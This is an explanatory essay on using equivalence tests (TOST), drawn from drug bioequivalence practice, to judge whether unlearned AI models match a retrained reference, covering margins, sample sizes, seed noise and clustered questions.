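The utility check would catch Block and colleagues' RMU models and a model that Ju and colleagues treated with negative preference optimisation. That model passed the significance test on 200 questions with a p-value of 0.088, although its utility had fallen from the original model's 0.626 to 0.096. Ju and colleagues conclude that forget quality alone doesn't capture the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. But catching PDU and GRUN-NPO would also require a fluency check on the forget topic.

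### Is the score good enough for ranking?

The best defence of forget quality is that TOFU is a benchmark for comparing methods, and researchers can decide which of two methods is better without proving equivalence. If they test every method on the same forget set, n is constant and the p-value always falls as the KS distance rises, so ranking single runs by p-value gives the same order as ranking them by distance. Sample size then doesn't affect the ranking, as long as nobody compares scores across forget sets.

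The test was also strong enough for the methods available in 2024, because they left models far enough from the reference for 40 questions to show the difference. None of Maini and colleagues' four baselines reached a p-value of 0.05 on the 40-question set, even when unlearning ran for ten passes over the data instead of five on the smaller of their two models. The set is less useful for better methods, which come closer to the reference. GUARD-IT's distance from the reference on this set was 0.15 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 0.125 for one with 3 billion. Two of Maini and colleagues' own references were 0.15 apart on 40 questions. Once a method is this close, a further improvement in its score could easily be noise.

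Researchers also tend to average the forget-quality p-value over several seeds, and the averages no longer rank methods by their distance from the reference. Block and colleagues ran SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, five times on the 400-question set with the same settings. The p-values were 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367, with an average of 0.536. A method that produced only the best and worst of these runs, with distances of 0.035 and 0.127, would have an average distance of 0.081 and an average forget quality of 0.485. A method with a distance of 0.08 every time would be slightly closer to the reference on average but would score only 0.155. Averaging p-values favours erratic methods because one very close run counts for more than several fairly close ones.

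Ranking methods by forget quality doesn't screen out collapsed models either. On the 200-question set, RMU ranked fifth of the eleven methods that Block and colleagues compared, with an average forget quality of 0.532, even though the model it produced no longer works. ULD ranked lower, at 0.169, although its answers to other questions stayed almost as accurate as the original model's.

Researchers use the score for more than ranking. Turani and colleagues call 0.05 TOFU's "indistinguishability threshold" and describe GUARD-IT as clearing it by a wide margin on the 40-question set. That is a claim about how close one model is to the reference, which the defence based on ranking doesn't cover. Reporting the KS distance with a confidence interval would be better both for ranking methods and for judging closeness. Researchers could average the distance over seeds without favouring erratic methods,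 and a wide interval would show when 40 questions were too few. They would still have to decide how small a distance is small enough, preferably before seeing the results.

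## How does an equivalence test work?

In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses a *margin*, the largest difference from the reference that would not matter, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from the regulation of generic medicines.

### Proving that two drugs are the same

Two pills can contain the same amount of the same drug and still work differently. In the United States, a copied medicine once only had to contain the right amount of the active ingredient, according to BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence*. Manufacturers could change the size of the drug particles or the inactive filler without testing the result in people. After the filler in phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, changed from calcium sulphate to lactose, some patients were poisoned by the drug and others had seizures it should have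 prevented.

Regulators therefore wanted evidence that a copy delivers the drug to the bloodstream as the original does. In a typical study, volunteers take both products at different times, and researchers measure the concentration of the drug in their blood. If the averages for the two products are close enough, the products are *bioequivalent*, and the maker of the copy does not have to repeat the original's clinical trials. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 made this the basis for approving generics in the United States, and a very large industry developed as a result.

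Many companies still analysed these studies with a difference test. Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared their method with TOST in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), which remains a standard reference. In May 2026 the FDA replaced its 2001 guidance with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, which includes methods for drugs whose absorption varies a lot.

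Psychologists took up equivalence tests much later, during the replication crisis. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's online textbook, gives the example of Daryl Bem's experiments, which seemed to show that people could predict the future. Researchers who repeated such experiments without finding an effect wanted to show that any effect was too small to matter.

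### The two tests and the 90% interval

Write D for the true difference between the two models, meaning the treated model's score minus the reference's over the whole pool of questions, and Δ for the margin. The treated model can fail to match in two ways, and each has its own null hypothesis:

Too low: D ≤ −Δ

Too high: D ≥ Δ

The evaluator tests them separately. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

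z₁ = (d + Δ)/SE for "too low"

z₂ = (Δ − d)/SE for "too high"

z₁ is the number of standard errors by which the observed difference is above the lower limit, and z₂ is the number by which it is below the upper limit. At the 5% level, each must be at least 1.645, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. If both are, the evaluator rejects both null hypotheses and concludes that D lies between −Δ and Δ. Schuirmann's version uses the t distribution, which sets a slightly higher threshold in small studies. The threshold is 1.812 for a simple trial with 12 volunteers, but with hundreds of questions it is very close to 1.645.

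The rule is easier to apply using a confidence interval. The condition z₁ ≥ 1.645 rearranges to d − 1.645 SE ≥ −Δ, and z₂ ≥ 1.645 rearranges to d + 1.645 SE ≤ Δ. The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% outside at each end. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when this interval lies inside the margin. The probability of passing a model that is too far away is still at most 5%, so using a 90% interval instead of the more familiar 95% does not lower the standard.

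### Why running two tests needs no correction

Running many tests normally raises the risk of a false positive. An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and reports a finding if any of them succeeds has a 64% chance of a false positive when there is nothing to find. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter.

TOST doesn't need this because a model must pass both tests. Suppose the treated model's true score is exactly Δ above the reference's, just far enough that it should fail. It has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test for "too high". It must also pass the test for "too low", which can't raise its overall chance of passing above 5%. The same holds at the lower limit, and since a model's true score can't be both too high and too low, the two 5% risks don't add up.

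Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and Roger Berger and Jason Hsu applied the idea to bioequivalence in a 1996 paper. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger distinguishes it from the union–intersection test, whose individual tests do have to be stricter than the overall level.

The argument also applies to several endpoints. An evaluator could require equivalence on accuracy, on fluency within the forget topic and on general ability, each at the 5% level and without correction. This would make it harder for a broken model to pass by matching the reference on one measure by accident. But good models would also fail more often. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests would pass all three only 73% of the time. The protection also disappears if the evaluator tests twenty measures and reports only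 those that came out equivalent.

### Imprecise studies should not pass

The "power approach", which Schuirmann wanted to replace, was stricter than TOFU's forget quality. A company ran a difference test and, if the result was not significant, estimated the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin. It could claim equivalence only if the estimated power was at least 80%.

Schuirmann showed that this approach can reward imprecision. For example, a trial might have 12 volunteers, a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the drugs pass. With a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the drugs fail, although this trial is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20. Under TOST, the drugs fail in the imprecise trial, where the interval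 reaches 10 + 1.812 × 6 = 20.9, just outside the margin, and pass in the precise one, where it reaches only 13.6.

Users of the power approach also often misjudged its error rate. Many assumed that it passed drugs at the edge of the margin at most 5% of the time, because they ran the difference test at the 5% level. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum rate was 6% in a trial with 12 volunteers and almost 12% in one with about a hundred, and would approach 20% in still larger trials. With TOST, the rate never exceeds the chosen 5%.

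TOST has a weakness in the other direction, because even a perfect match will seldom pass if the study is noisy. In one of Schuirmann's examples, two drugs with identical averages had less than a 25% chance of passing. Walter Hauck and Sharon Anderson had proposed a test that passes equivalent drugs more often. Its p-value is the difference between the p-values of TOST's two tests, whereas TOST uses the larger of the two. If the two are 0.44 and 0.40, TOST's p-value is 0.44 and Hauck and Anderson's is 0.04. A study that could rule out neither a large deficit nor a large excess would then count as strong evidence against both. Schuirmann thought this unacceptable, and it would be worse in a safety evaluation, where the developer often decides how much data to collect.

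### Two treated models and one reference

In this invented example, a model correctly answers 95% of the questions about its forget set before an intervention. A retrained reference answers 40% correctly, and the evaluator has fixed the margin at 5 percentage points. Treated model A scores 42%, and treated model B, which is degenerate, scores 3%.

With 2,000 questions per model, the standard error of the difference between A and the reference is

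√(0.42 × 0.58/2000 + 0.40 × 0.60/2000) = 0.0155, or about 1.55 points.

The observed difference is 2 points, so z₁ is (2 + 5)/1.55 = 4.5 and z₂ is (5 − 2)/1.55 = 1.9. Both exceed 1.645. The p-values are about 0.000003 and 0.027, and the larger is TOST's p-value. The 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, inside the margin, so A passes.

With only 400 questions per model, the standard error rises to 3.5 points and the interval runs from −3.7 to 7.7. The evaluator can still rule out that A is 5 points too low, but not that it is 5 points too high, so the result is inconclusive. No treated model could have passed this test, because even one that scored exactly 40% would have had an interval of 5.7 points either side of zero, which is wider than the 5-point margin. The number of questions needed depends on the margin, and the evaluator should settle both before the test.

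B is 37 points below the reference. On 2,000 questions, the interval for this difference runs from −38.9 to −35.1, so B fails the equivalence test. It would also fail on 400 questions. But both models pass a one-sided threshold of "accuracy below 45%", and B ranks first. Adding a significance test to the threshold would not help, because both models' accuracies are significantly below 45% on 2,000 questions.

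The calculation treats all the answers as independent. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, Miller's question-by-question analysis would narrow A's interval on 2,000 questions to between 0.2 and 3.8. On 400 questions, the interval would still run from −2.0 to 6.0.

Questions that come in groups have the opposite effect and widen the interval. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, develop intervals for clustered test data, such as several records from one patient. TOFU's questions form similar clusters by author, because a model that remembers an author tends to answer many questions about that author correctly. Suppose the 2,000 questions covered 100 authors and results within an author had a correlation of 0.1. Without pairing, the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large, and A's interval would run from −2.4 to 6.4, which is inconclusive. Hong and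 colleagues' method adds up the deviations within each cluster before estimating the variance, so 100 authors count as 100 independent units, however many questions there are about each.

The example also treats the two models as fixed, as Hong and colleagues do. The interval accounts for variation in the choice of questions but not in the training seed. If the developer retrained the reference with another seed and it scored 38%, A's interval on 2,000 independent questions would become 1.5 to 6.5, and the verdict would change from equivalent to inconclusive. A's pass therefore applies only to one treated model and one reference. To claim that an unlearning method reliably produces a match, the evaluator would have to train several models and account for the variation between seeds.

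### Equivalence, non-inferiority and superiority

A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of TOST's two tests. For a score where higher is better, Hong and colleagues define the null hypothesis as the candidate model being worse than the reference by at least the margin (D ≤ −Δ). Rejecting it shows that any loss is tolerable. An evaluator might use this test for general ability. If the reference scores 65% on MMLU and the treated model scores 70%, there is little reason to fail the treated model.

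People who see a lower score on forget questions as safer would call a model "worse" when its score is higher. Their null hypothesis would be D ≥ Δ, the same one TOST uses to test for "too high". B passes that test easily, with a z₂ of 36. To stop a broken model from passing, the evaluator therefore has to apply the lower limit as well as use a retrained reference.

A *superiority test* requires evidence that a model is better than the reference or a fixed benchmark. If lower scores on the forget questions are better, B is far better than the reference. A rule such as "accuracy below 45%" amounts to a superiority test against a benchmark, though developers often apply it to the raw score without a statistical test.

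Software labels can make it unclear which direction counts as worse. The statistics package described in marginaleffects' *Equivalence Tests* calls the test against the lower limit "non-inferiority" and the test against the upper limit "non-superiority", whatever the score measures. In one example, it tests an estimate of 19.7, with a standard error of 1, against a range from 17 to 18. The non-inferiority p-value is 0.004 because the estimate is clearly above 17. The non-superiority p-value is 0.95 because the estimate is probably above 18 too. The equivalence p-value is the larger of the two, 0.95. Reporting only the 0.004 would present a value outside the range as a success.

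TOST alone has two outcomes, "equivalent" and "not shown to be equivalent". It puts B in the same category as A on 400 questions, although B is certainly too low and A may be fine. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) recommend *three-sided testing*, which also tests whether the difference is clearly below or above the margin. They report that the extra outcomes don't raise error rates or reduce power. The table applies three-sided testing to the example, using 90% intervals throughout, and compares it with the non-inferiority test for people who treat lower scores as better.

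| Model and number of questions | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Non-inferiority, lower is better | Equivalence, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,000 | −0.6 to 4.6 | Passes | Equivalent |
| A, 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 | Passes | Equivalent, though detectably different |
| A, 400 | −3.7 to 7.7 | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| B, 2,000 | −38.9 to −35.1 | Passes | Not equivalent: too low |
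| Original model, 2,000 | 53.0 to 57.0 | Fails | Not equivalent: too high |

The row for 10,000 questions shows what would happen if A and the reference again scored 42% and 40%. A would then fail a difference test, with a p-value of 0.004, but would still pass TOST.

When a test is inconclusive, a developer must still decide whether to release the model. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, Lindley (1998) replied to Berger and Hsu that judging bioequivalence is a decision and not purely a matter of inference. He weighed the losses from each possible mistake and found that the results could differ seriously from those of significance tests. His objection applies to AI models too. TOST limits wrong passes to 5% whether the forget set holds a novelist's biography or instructions for making a nerve agent, and it ignores the losses from rejecting a good model. An evaluator could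 set a stricter level for more dangerous material. Still, a fixed level is more practical than Lindley's approach in one way, because developers and regulators can agree on the result without first agreeing on the losses.

### A high p-value does not prove a difference

People who know that a non-significant difference doesn't prove a match can still make the reverse mistake with TOST, by treating a failure to show equivalence as proof of a difference. Schuirmann warned against this in 1987. When a drug study fails to show equivalence, a further study of the same products might still show it.

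Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, make this mistake in an otherwise welcome use of the test. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on passages of old Dutch literature, translated into modern Dutch and into English, then used negative preference optimisation to make it forget some of the works. An AI judge compared the model's writing with the original passages and scored the similarity of style, plot, characters and other features from 0 to 1. They ran TOST on nine measures in each language, made up of the judge's scores and three standard measures of word overlap. They chose a margin of ±0.1, about half a step on the judge's scale.

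None of the 18 comparisons showed equivalence, with p-values ranging from 0.30 to 0.99. The null hypothesis in TOST is that the models differ by the margin or more, and a high p-value only means that the data haven't ruled out a difference that large. The table's caption incorrectly treats any value above 0.05 as a rejection of equivalence, which TOST can't provide.

A TOST p-value of 0.95 or above means that the whole 90% interval lies outside the margin, which is good evidence of a real difference. Three of the 18 comparisons reach that level: exact copying in both languages, and BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, in English. The other 15 are inconclusive, although in three of them the observed difference is inside the margin. For the similarity of fictional worlds in English, the observed difference is −0.08 with a p-value of 0.30, which implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.14 to −0.02.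 The true difference could easily be inside or outside the margin.

The paper is also inconsistent about which models it compares. According to the text, the tests compare the treated model with the baseline, the Llama model before any fine-tuning on the literature. According to the table, they compare it with the fine-tuned model, on works that the treated model was supposed to keep. Equivalence to the baseline would suggest that the treated model had lost the influence of the literature, while equivalence to the fine-tuned model on the retained works would show that unlearning had not affected them.

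Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the treated model has not returned to its baseline. This is almost certainly true for the retained works, where the treated model still scored around 0.8 for style and content while the English baseline scored around 0.3, but unlearning was not meant to remove those works. On the works it was meant to remove, the English baseline averaged about 0.2 and the treated models about 0.2 to 0.3. That gap is close to the margin of 0.1 and could fall on either side of it, so "inconclusive" may well be the right verdict.

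## How wide may the margin be, and how much data does it demand?

Any model will pass if the margin is wide enough. Model B, the degenerate model that scored 3% when the reference scored 40%, would have counted as equivalent on 2,000 questions if the evaluator had chosen a margin of 39 points instead of 5. Small changes to the margin can also change the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route each word to specialised sub-networks. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. The paper also includes a model with another kind of router as an example of a real difference. Its loss was 0.033 lower, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041, so even this model would have counted as equivalent under the paper's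 widest margin, 0.05.

### The whole effect and the tolerable loss

Drug regulators set a non-inferiority margin in two steps. Suppose a company compares a new antibiotic with an established one, because giving sick patients a placebo would be unethical. The company first estimates from earlier trials how much better the established drug is than a placebo. The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials calls this whole effect M1. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than M1, it is still better than a placebo. The company then uses judgement as well as evidence to choose M2, the largest loss of effect that would be medically acceptable. M2 can't exceed M1 and is usually much smaller.

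The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until May 2026, similarly distinguishes "absolute efficacy", or being better than a placebo, from "relative efficacy", or being not much worse than the comparator. The draft is meant to replace the agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which requires both clinical and statistical reasons for a margin and gives no single rule that covers all cases.

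In unlearning, the original model corresponds to the placebo and the retrained reference to the established drug. If the original scores 95% on the forget set and the reference 40%, leaving out the data lowers the score by 55 points, which is M1. Showing that a treated model is less than 55 points above the reference would only show that the treatment lowered the score. To preserve 90% of the effect, M2 must be 5.5 points, so the evaluator has to show that the treated model's true score is below 45.5%. Trials of heart drugs often require a new drug to preserve only half of the effect. Here that standard would allow a score of up to 67.5%, which few people would consider low enough to count as unlearning.

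M1 is an estimate, so drug companies usually take the lower end of its confidence interval. With 400 questions per model, the 95% interval for the 55-point effect runs from 49.7 to 60.3. A tenth of 49.7 is 5.0, so the 5-point margin is defensible for this example.

A 5-point margin would not be defensible everywhere. In the chemistry example, the original scored 70% and the reference 52%, so the effect of leaving out the data is 18 points, and a tenth of that is 1.8. If the reference had scored 66%, the effect would be only 4 points, and a developer could pass the test by doing nothing, because the untreated original would be within 5 points of the reference. The margin therefore has to be smaller than this effect.

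Drug companies also have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. The European draft calls for a stricter margin when this is doubtful. In slides on margins for weight-loss drugs and antidepressants, Wright (2024) recommends pooling the earlier trials to establish the size of the effect, but notes that there may be more than one effect to choose from, since trials in different regions or conditions may give different results. AI evaluators can give the original model, the treated model and the reference the same questions on the same day, so they need the constancy assumption only if they take the effect from another model or benchmark.

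The two-step method does not set the lower limit. A treated model that scores below the reference has more than the whole "effect", so a drug-style calculation would never fail it. The evaluator needs to justify the lower limit separately, for example by deciding how much unexplained loss of ability is acceptable. Using 5 points in both directions is a sensible convention here, but an evaluator who worries more about leaked knowledge than about damage could declare unequal limits in advance.

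### Ratios, and limits that widen with noise

Bioequivalence studies compare two products by the ratio of their average drug levels in the blood. Under *ICH M13A*, the international guideline for ordinary tablets and capsules, the 90% confidence interval for this ratio should lie between 80.00% and 125.00%. These limits are reciprocals (1/0.80 = 1.25), so both are 0.223 from zero on a logarithmic scale, and it makes no difference which product is the numerator.

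For a reference that scores 40%, these limits would be 32% and 50%. Model A, which scored 42%, would pass even on 400 questions, where the interval for its ratio to the reference is 0.91 to 1.21. The same data were inconclusive with a 5-point margin. But the limits change if the evaluator counts wrong answers instead. The reference gets 60% wrong, so the limits become 48% and 75% wrong, or 52% and 25% right. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, which is exactly the lower limit. Ratios are also very strict for rare events. If the reference gives a harmful reply 2% of the time, the treated model's rate must be between 1.6% and 2.5%, and an evaluator would need about 17,000 prompts per model to have a good chance of showing this. Differences in percentage points are safer for accuracy. For rare harmful replies, a 5-point margin would be far too wide, so the evaluator has to choose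 a margin between that and the strict ratio limits.

Some drugs are absorbed so erratically that one person's blood levels vary a lot from dose to dose. Even a perfect copy of such a drug would need a very large study to pass the fixed limits. Regulators therefore allow wider limits when the original product is highly variable. Researchers measure this variability by giving the same people the original more than once. In the European method, the limits for peak blood level are exp(±0.76s), where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that level within a person. The limits start to widen when the variability exceeds 30% and stop widening at 50%, where they reach about 70% and 143%. The observed ratio must still be between 80% and 125%. For drugs where a small change in dose is dangerous, the FDA uses scaling to narrow the limits instead.

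Neither group has a shared international rule yet. The FDA expects a public draft of one, M13C, in June 2027. The latest addition to the series, ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), covers when a company can skip the study for additional strengths of a tablet.

An evaluator could copy the idea and set the margin at, for example, two standard deviations of the reference's score across training seeds. If the standard deviation were 3.5 points, the margin would be 7 points. If less stable training raised the standard deviation to 7 points, the margin would be 14 points, and a treated model could score anywhere from 26% to 54% and still fall within it.

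I think this would be a mistake in most safety evaluations.

A developer who trains the reference can make it noisier, for example by stopping early or choosing unstable settings, whereas a generic manufacturer can't make the original drug more variable. The wider limits also have a medical reason, since patients have taken the original drug safely despite its variation, but nothing similar is known about the variation between retrained models. Seed noise should determine how many models the developer trains. If it influences the margin at all, the evaluator should cap the margin at a fixed value below M2.

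### How AI researchers choose their margins

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original and found that none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

A known difference that matters is one good basis for a margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether the eight models in its "ceiling" group are equivalent on fidelity deviation. It uses a margin of 5 points because the gap between this group and the "high-fidelity" group is 30 to 48 points. This is close to the reasoning behind M1 and M2, with a tolerable loss of 10% to 17% of the gap. The paper also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

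Other papers compare the margin with noise. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares two models on a five-point rating scale, with a margin of 0.25. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation of the ratings, would have given 0.44. The stricter choice was wise, because the rule of thumb widens the margin when raters are less consistent. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, only just inside the margin.

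In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector of AI-generated speech, made by the company where most of them work, is equally accurate for different groups of speakers and kinds of content. They used a margin of 2 points and a 99% interval. They support this choice by pointing out that it is stricter than the standards used in three clinical trials, including CAP-IT, which used 8 points and a 90% interval to compare antibiotic treatments for children with pneumonia. But CAP-IT's margin concerned how many children needed more antibiotics, so it has no bearing on how many errors a speech detector may make.

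The detector was 98.3% accurate overall. For two groups of equal size, a 2-point margin would therefore allow error rates as far apart as 0.7% and 2.7%, the second nearly four times the first. The detector was wrong for 1.3% of recordings by speakers from the eastern United States and 2.3% of those by speakers from the west. The interval for this difference, 0.3 to 1.7 points, lies inside the margin, so the two groups count as equivalent even though the error rate was about 1.8 times as high for western speakers.

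Müller and colleagues also defend the margin by appealing to the precision of their data. When they split sets of 2,560 recordings into random halves, two of the four splits failed the test, although the halves differed only by chance. They take this as a sign that the margin is strict. The failures show that 1,280 recordings per group are too few for a 2-point margin at this confidence level, but they do not show that a 2-point difference is harmless.

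Choosing a margin after seeing the results is riskier still. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) change a model's internal activity along a direction that makes harmful tool calls more or less frequent. They calculated the direction once from the model's own behaviour and once from that of a compressed copy, and a reviewer suggested testing whether the two directions had equivalent effects within 7 points. All five comparisons passed. Bonás and colleagues label the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had established that a 7-point difference is negligible. The M1 rule shows how much the meaning of the same margin can vary.

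| Model and intended change in harmful calls | Effect of the model's own direction, in points | 7 points as a share of that effect | Interval for the difference between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, more | +76.5 | 9% | −4.1 to 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fewer | −26.5 | 26% | −5.5 to 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more | +19.7 | 36% | −1.3 to 3.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B, more | +6.3 | 112% | −3.4 to 0.3 |
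| Ministral-3-8B, fewer | −6.0 | 116% | −1.1 to 1.1 |

For Ministral, the margin is larger than the effect itself, so with enough data, a second direction that did nothing would have been declared equivalent to the first. The intervals show that the real directions were closer than that, which can't be concluded from the equivalence verdict alone.

Such cases are easier to judge when researchers state which analyses they planned before the runs. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) labels every main claim as confirmatory, registered, exploratory or descriptive. For the registered claims, Brom wrote down the analysis before the runs. One of these is a comparison of accuracy on clean and mistyped text, with a 2-point margin.

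### Reporting the smallest margin instead

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a fixed margin and should instead report the smallest margin that the data support. For TOST, this is the end of the 90% interval that is further from zero. It is 4.6 points for model A on 2,000 questions, 7.7 points for model A on 400 questions, and 38.9 points for model B. Over many studies, the true difference is guaranteed to be smaller than the reported margin at least 95% of the time. Readers who know how much harm each size of difference would do can then bound their own losses.

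The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the error rate beforehand. On 400 questions, model A's smallest margin is 7.7 points at an error rate of 5%, but 4.9 at 20%. A developer who picked the error rate because it gave a margin below 5 would lose the guarantee. Koobs and Koning address this problem with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. An e-value of 20 corresponds to rejection at the 5% level. Margins built from e-values remain valid even if a reader chooses among them afterwards, in the sense that the actual error rate divided by the stated one averages at most 1.

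Earlier statisticians objected to treating such a margin as a test result. Campbell and Gustafson noted that the data reject the corresponding hypothesis by construction, and Ng noted that an identical repeat of the study would reject it only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by how useful it is for decisions, and that their guarantee is no less formal than a test's.

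"Within 4.6 points" is more informative than "equivalent", but a regulator or developer must still decide whether 4.6 is acceptable, and a developer who sees the number first can easily find reasons why it is. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing M2 in advance and reporting the smallest margin that would have passed alongside the verdict. The evaluator should also report both ends of the interval, since a single number doesn't show whether the model's score may be too high or too low.

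*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest supportable margins for several comparisons but calls them "exclusion bounds" and doesn't declare equivalence. In one comparison, the estimated difference was −0.08 standard deviations and the smallest supportable margin was 0.43. The paper calls this result inconclusive because a difference of 0.43 could matter.

### How many questions?

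The number of questions follows from the margin. Suppose the treated model and the reference have the same true score. The treated model passes if the observed difference d satisfies

|d| + 1.645 SE < Δ

When the true difference is zero, d falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, the margin must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926 standard errors. With n separate questions per model and a true score of p, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p)/n), which gives

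n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.926²/Δ²

For p = 0.40 and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,645 questions per model. Since the margin is squared, halving it to 2.5 points quadruples n to about 6,580. The European draft's stricter standard, a 95% interval inside the margin, would raise n for the 5-point margin to about 2,020. In the chemistry example, preserving 90% of the 18-point effect would require a margin of 1.8 points and about 13,200 questions per model.

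These figures assume that the treated model's true score exactly matches the reference model's. If the treated model's true score is 42%, only 3 of the margin's 5 points are left, and the evaluator needs about 3,320 questions for 80% power. A model with that score would pass a 2,000-question test only about 61% of the time, so Model A's pass was somewhat lucky.

When both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can replace 2p(1 − p) with the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, this share is 24% and about 820 questions are enough. Singh measured the share for compressed models and their originals. It was typically 14% on MMLU but 4.8% on GPQA, so GPQA requires fewer questions even though it is a harder exam. A treated model and a retrained reference come from different training runs, so they may well disagree more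 often.

Singh's tables give 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin on MMLU, or 7,727 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. But the calculation uses 0.84 standard errors where the derivation above uses 1.28. The smaller value is right for a non-inferiority test, which has one limit. An equivalence test has two, so a perfectly matched model would have only a 60% chance of passing with 2,164 paired questions. Raising that chance to 80% should take about 3,000.

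Many benchmarks are too small for a strict margin. For a score of 40% without pairing, the narrowest margin that gives 80% power is about 10 points on a forget set of 400 questions, the size of TOFU's largest. On 40 questions, it is 32 points. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* fixed its margins in advance and found all three of its comparisons on GPQA Diamond inconclusive because that benchmark has only 198 questions. Widening the margins until 198 questions were enough would have made the test meaningless.

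### How many training runs?

More questions do not reduce the variation between training seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the developer trains k models on each side, the standard error from seed noise alone is σ√(2/k). The same reasoning as before gives

k = 2σ² × 2.926²/Δ²

With seed noise of 3.5 points and a margin of 5, k is 8.4, so the developer needs nine runs per side, or about ten if the noise has to be estimated from the same runs. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of runs. Under the scaled margin of two standard deviations, σ cancels out, so five runs per side would be enough no matter how unstable the reference is.

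The table shows how far the 90% interval extends on either side of the observed difference, assuming a true score of 40% and seed noise of 3.5 points. All runs use the same questions, so adding runs does not reduce the error from sampling those questions. The calculation leaves out any gain from pairing.

| Training runs per side | 400 questions | 2,000 questions | 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
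| 1 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

No treated model can pass with a 5-point margin when the figure is above 5. With one run per side, the figure is 8.1 even with an unlimited number of questions. With nine runs per side and 2,000 questions, a treated model that perfectly matched the reference would pass only about 43% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly ten runs per side and 10,000 questions.

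A claim about an unlearning method requires nine runs per side. A developer who wants to release one particular treated model can consider that model fixed and repeat only the reference runs. About five are enough, or six if the noise must also be estimated from them. Even that is a lot of retraining for a large model.

Seed noise can be large enough to matter in practice. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two seeds of the same configuration differed by 0.013 in loss, about two thirds of the stricter margin. Singh compared two compression methods and found that changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate them could reverse their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

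Repeating an evaluation is no substitute for retraining. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested equivalence within 5 points using three runs of a model at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from its answers. The paper acknowledges that the runs were not independent samples, because they differed only through small irregularities in the servers and hardware. The test used 5,000 items, but the records needed to pair them were not kept. The paper also notes that its margin equals the smallest effect it was trying to rule out. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) handles repeated runs better. It averages over seeds within each of ten models and uses the ten averages as its data, so extra seeds aren't counted as extra models.

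### Questions that come in groups

Clustering also raises the number of questions needed, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. With 20 questions per author and a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the factor is 2.9, so the 1,645 questions become about 4,770, spread over 239 authors. Writing more questions about the same authors helps only up to a point. With 100 authors, even an unlimited number of questions would count as at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 independent ones, so the test could never reach 80% power without pairing.

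Bonás and colleagues collected 800 responses for each main condition by running 40 scenarios in five languages, with four seeds per language. But the scenarios belong to 19 families of related requests, so the team calculated its intervals by resampling whole families.

*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) shows how little a small set of tasks can establish. It tested whether customer-service agents still completed their tasks about as well when given a tool that blocks calls it predicts will fail. The margin, declared in advance, was 0.10 on a success score from 0 to 1. Six variants of the experiment on the same 15 tasks produced 90 pairs of runs. Treating the pairs as independent gave an interval from −0.089 to 0.089 around an average difference of zero. Resampling whole tasks instead moved the upper end to 0.100.

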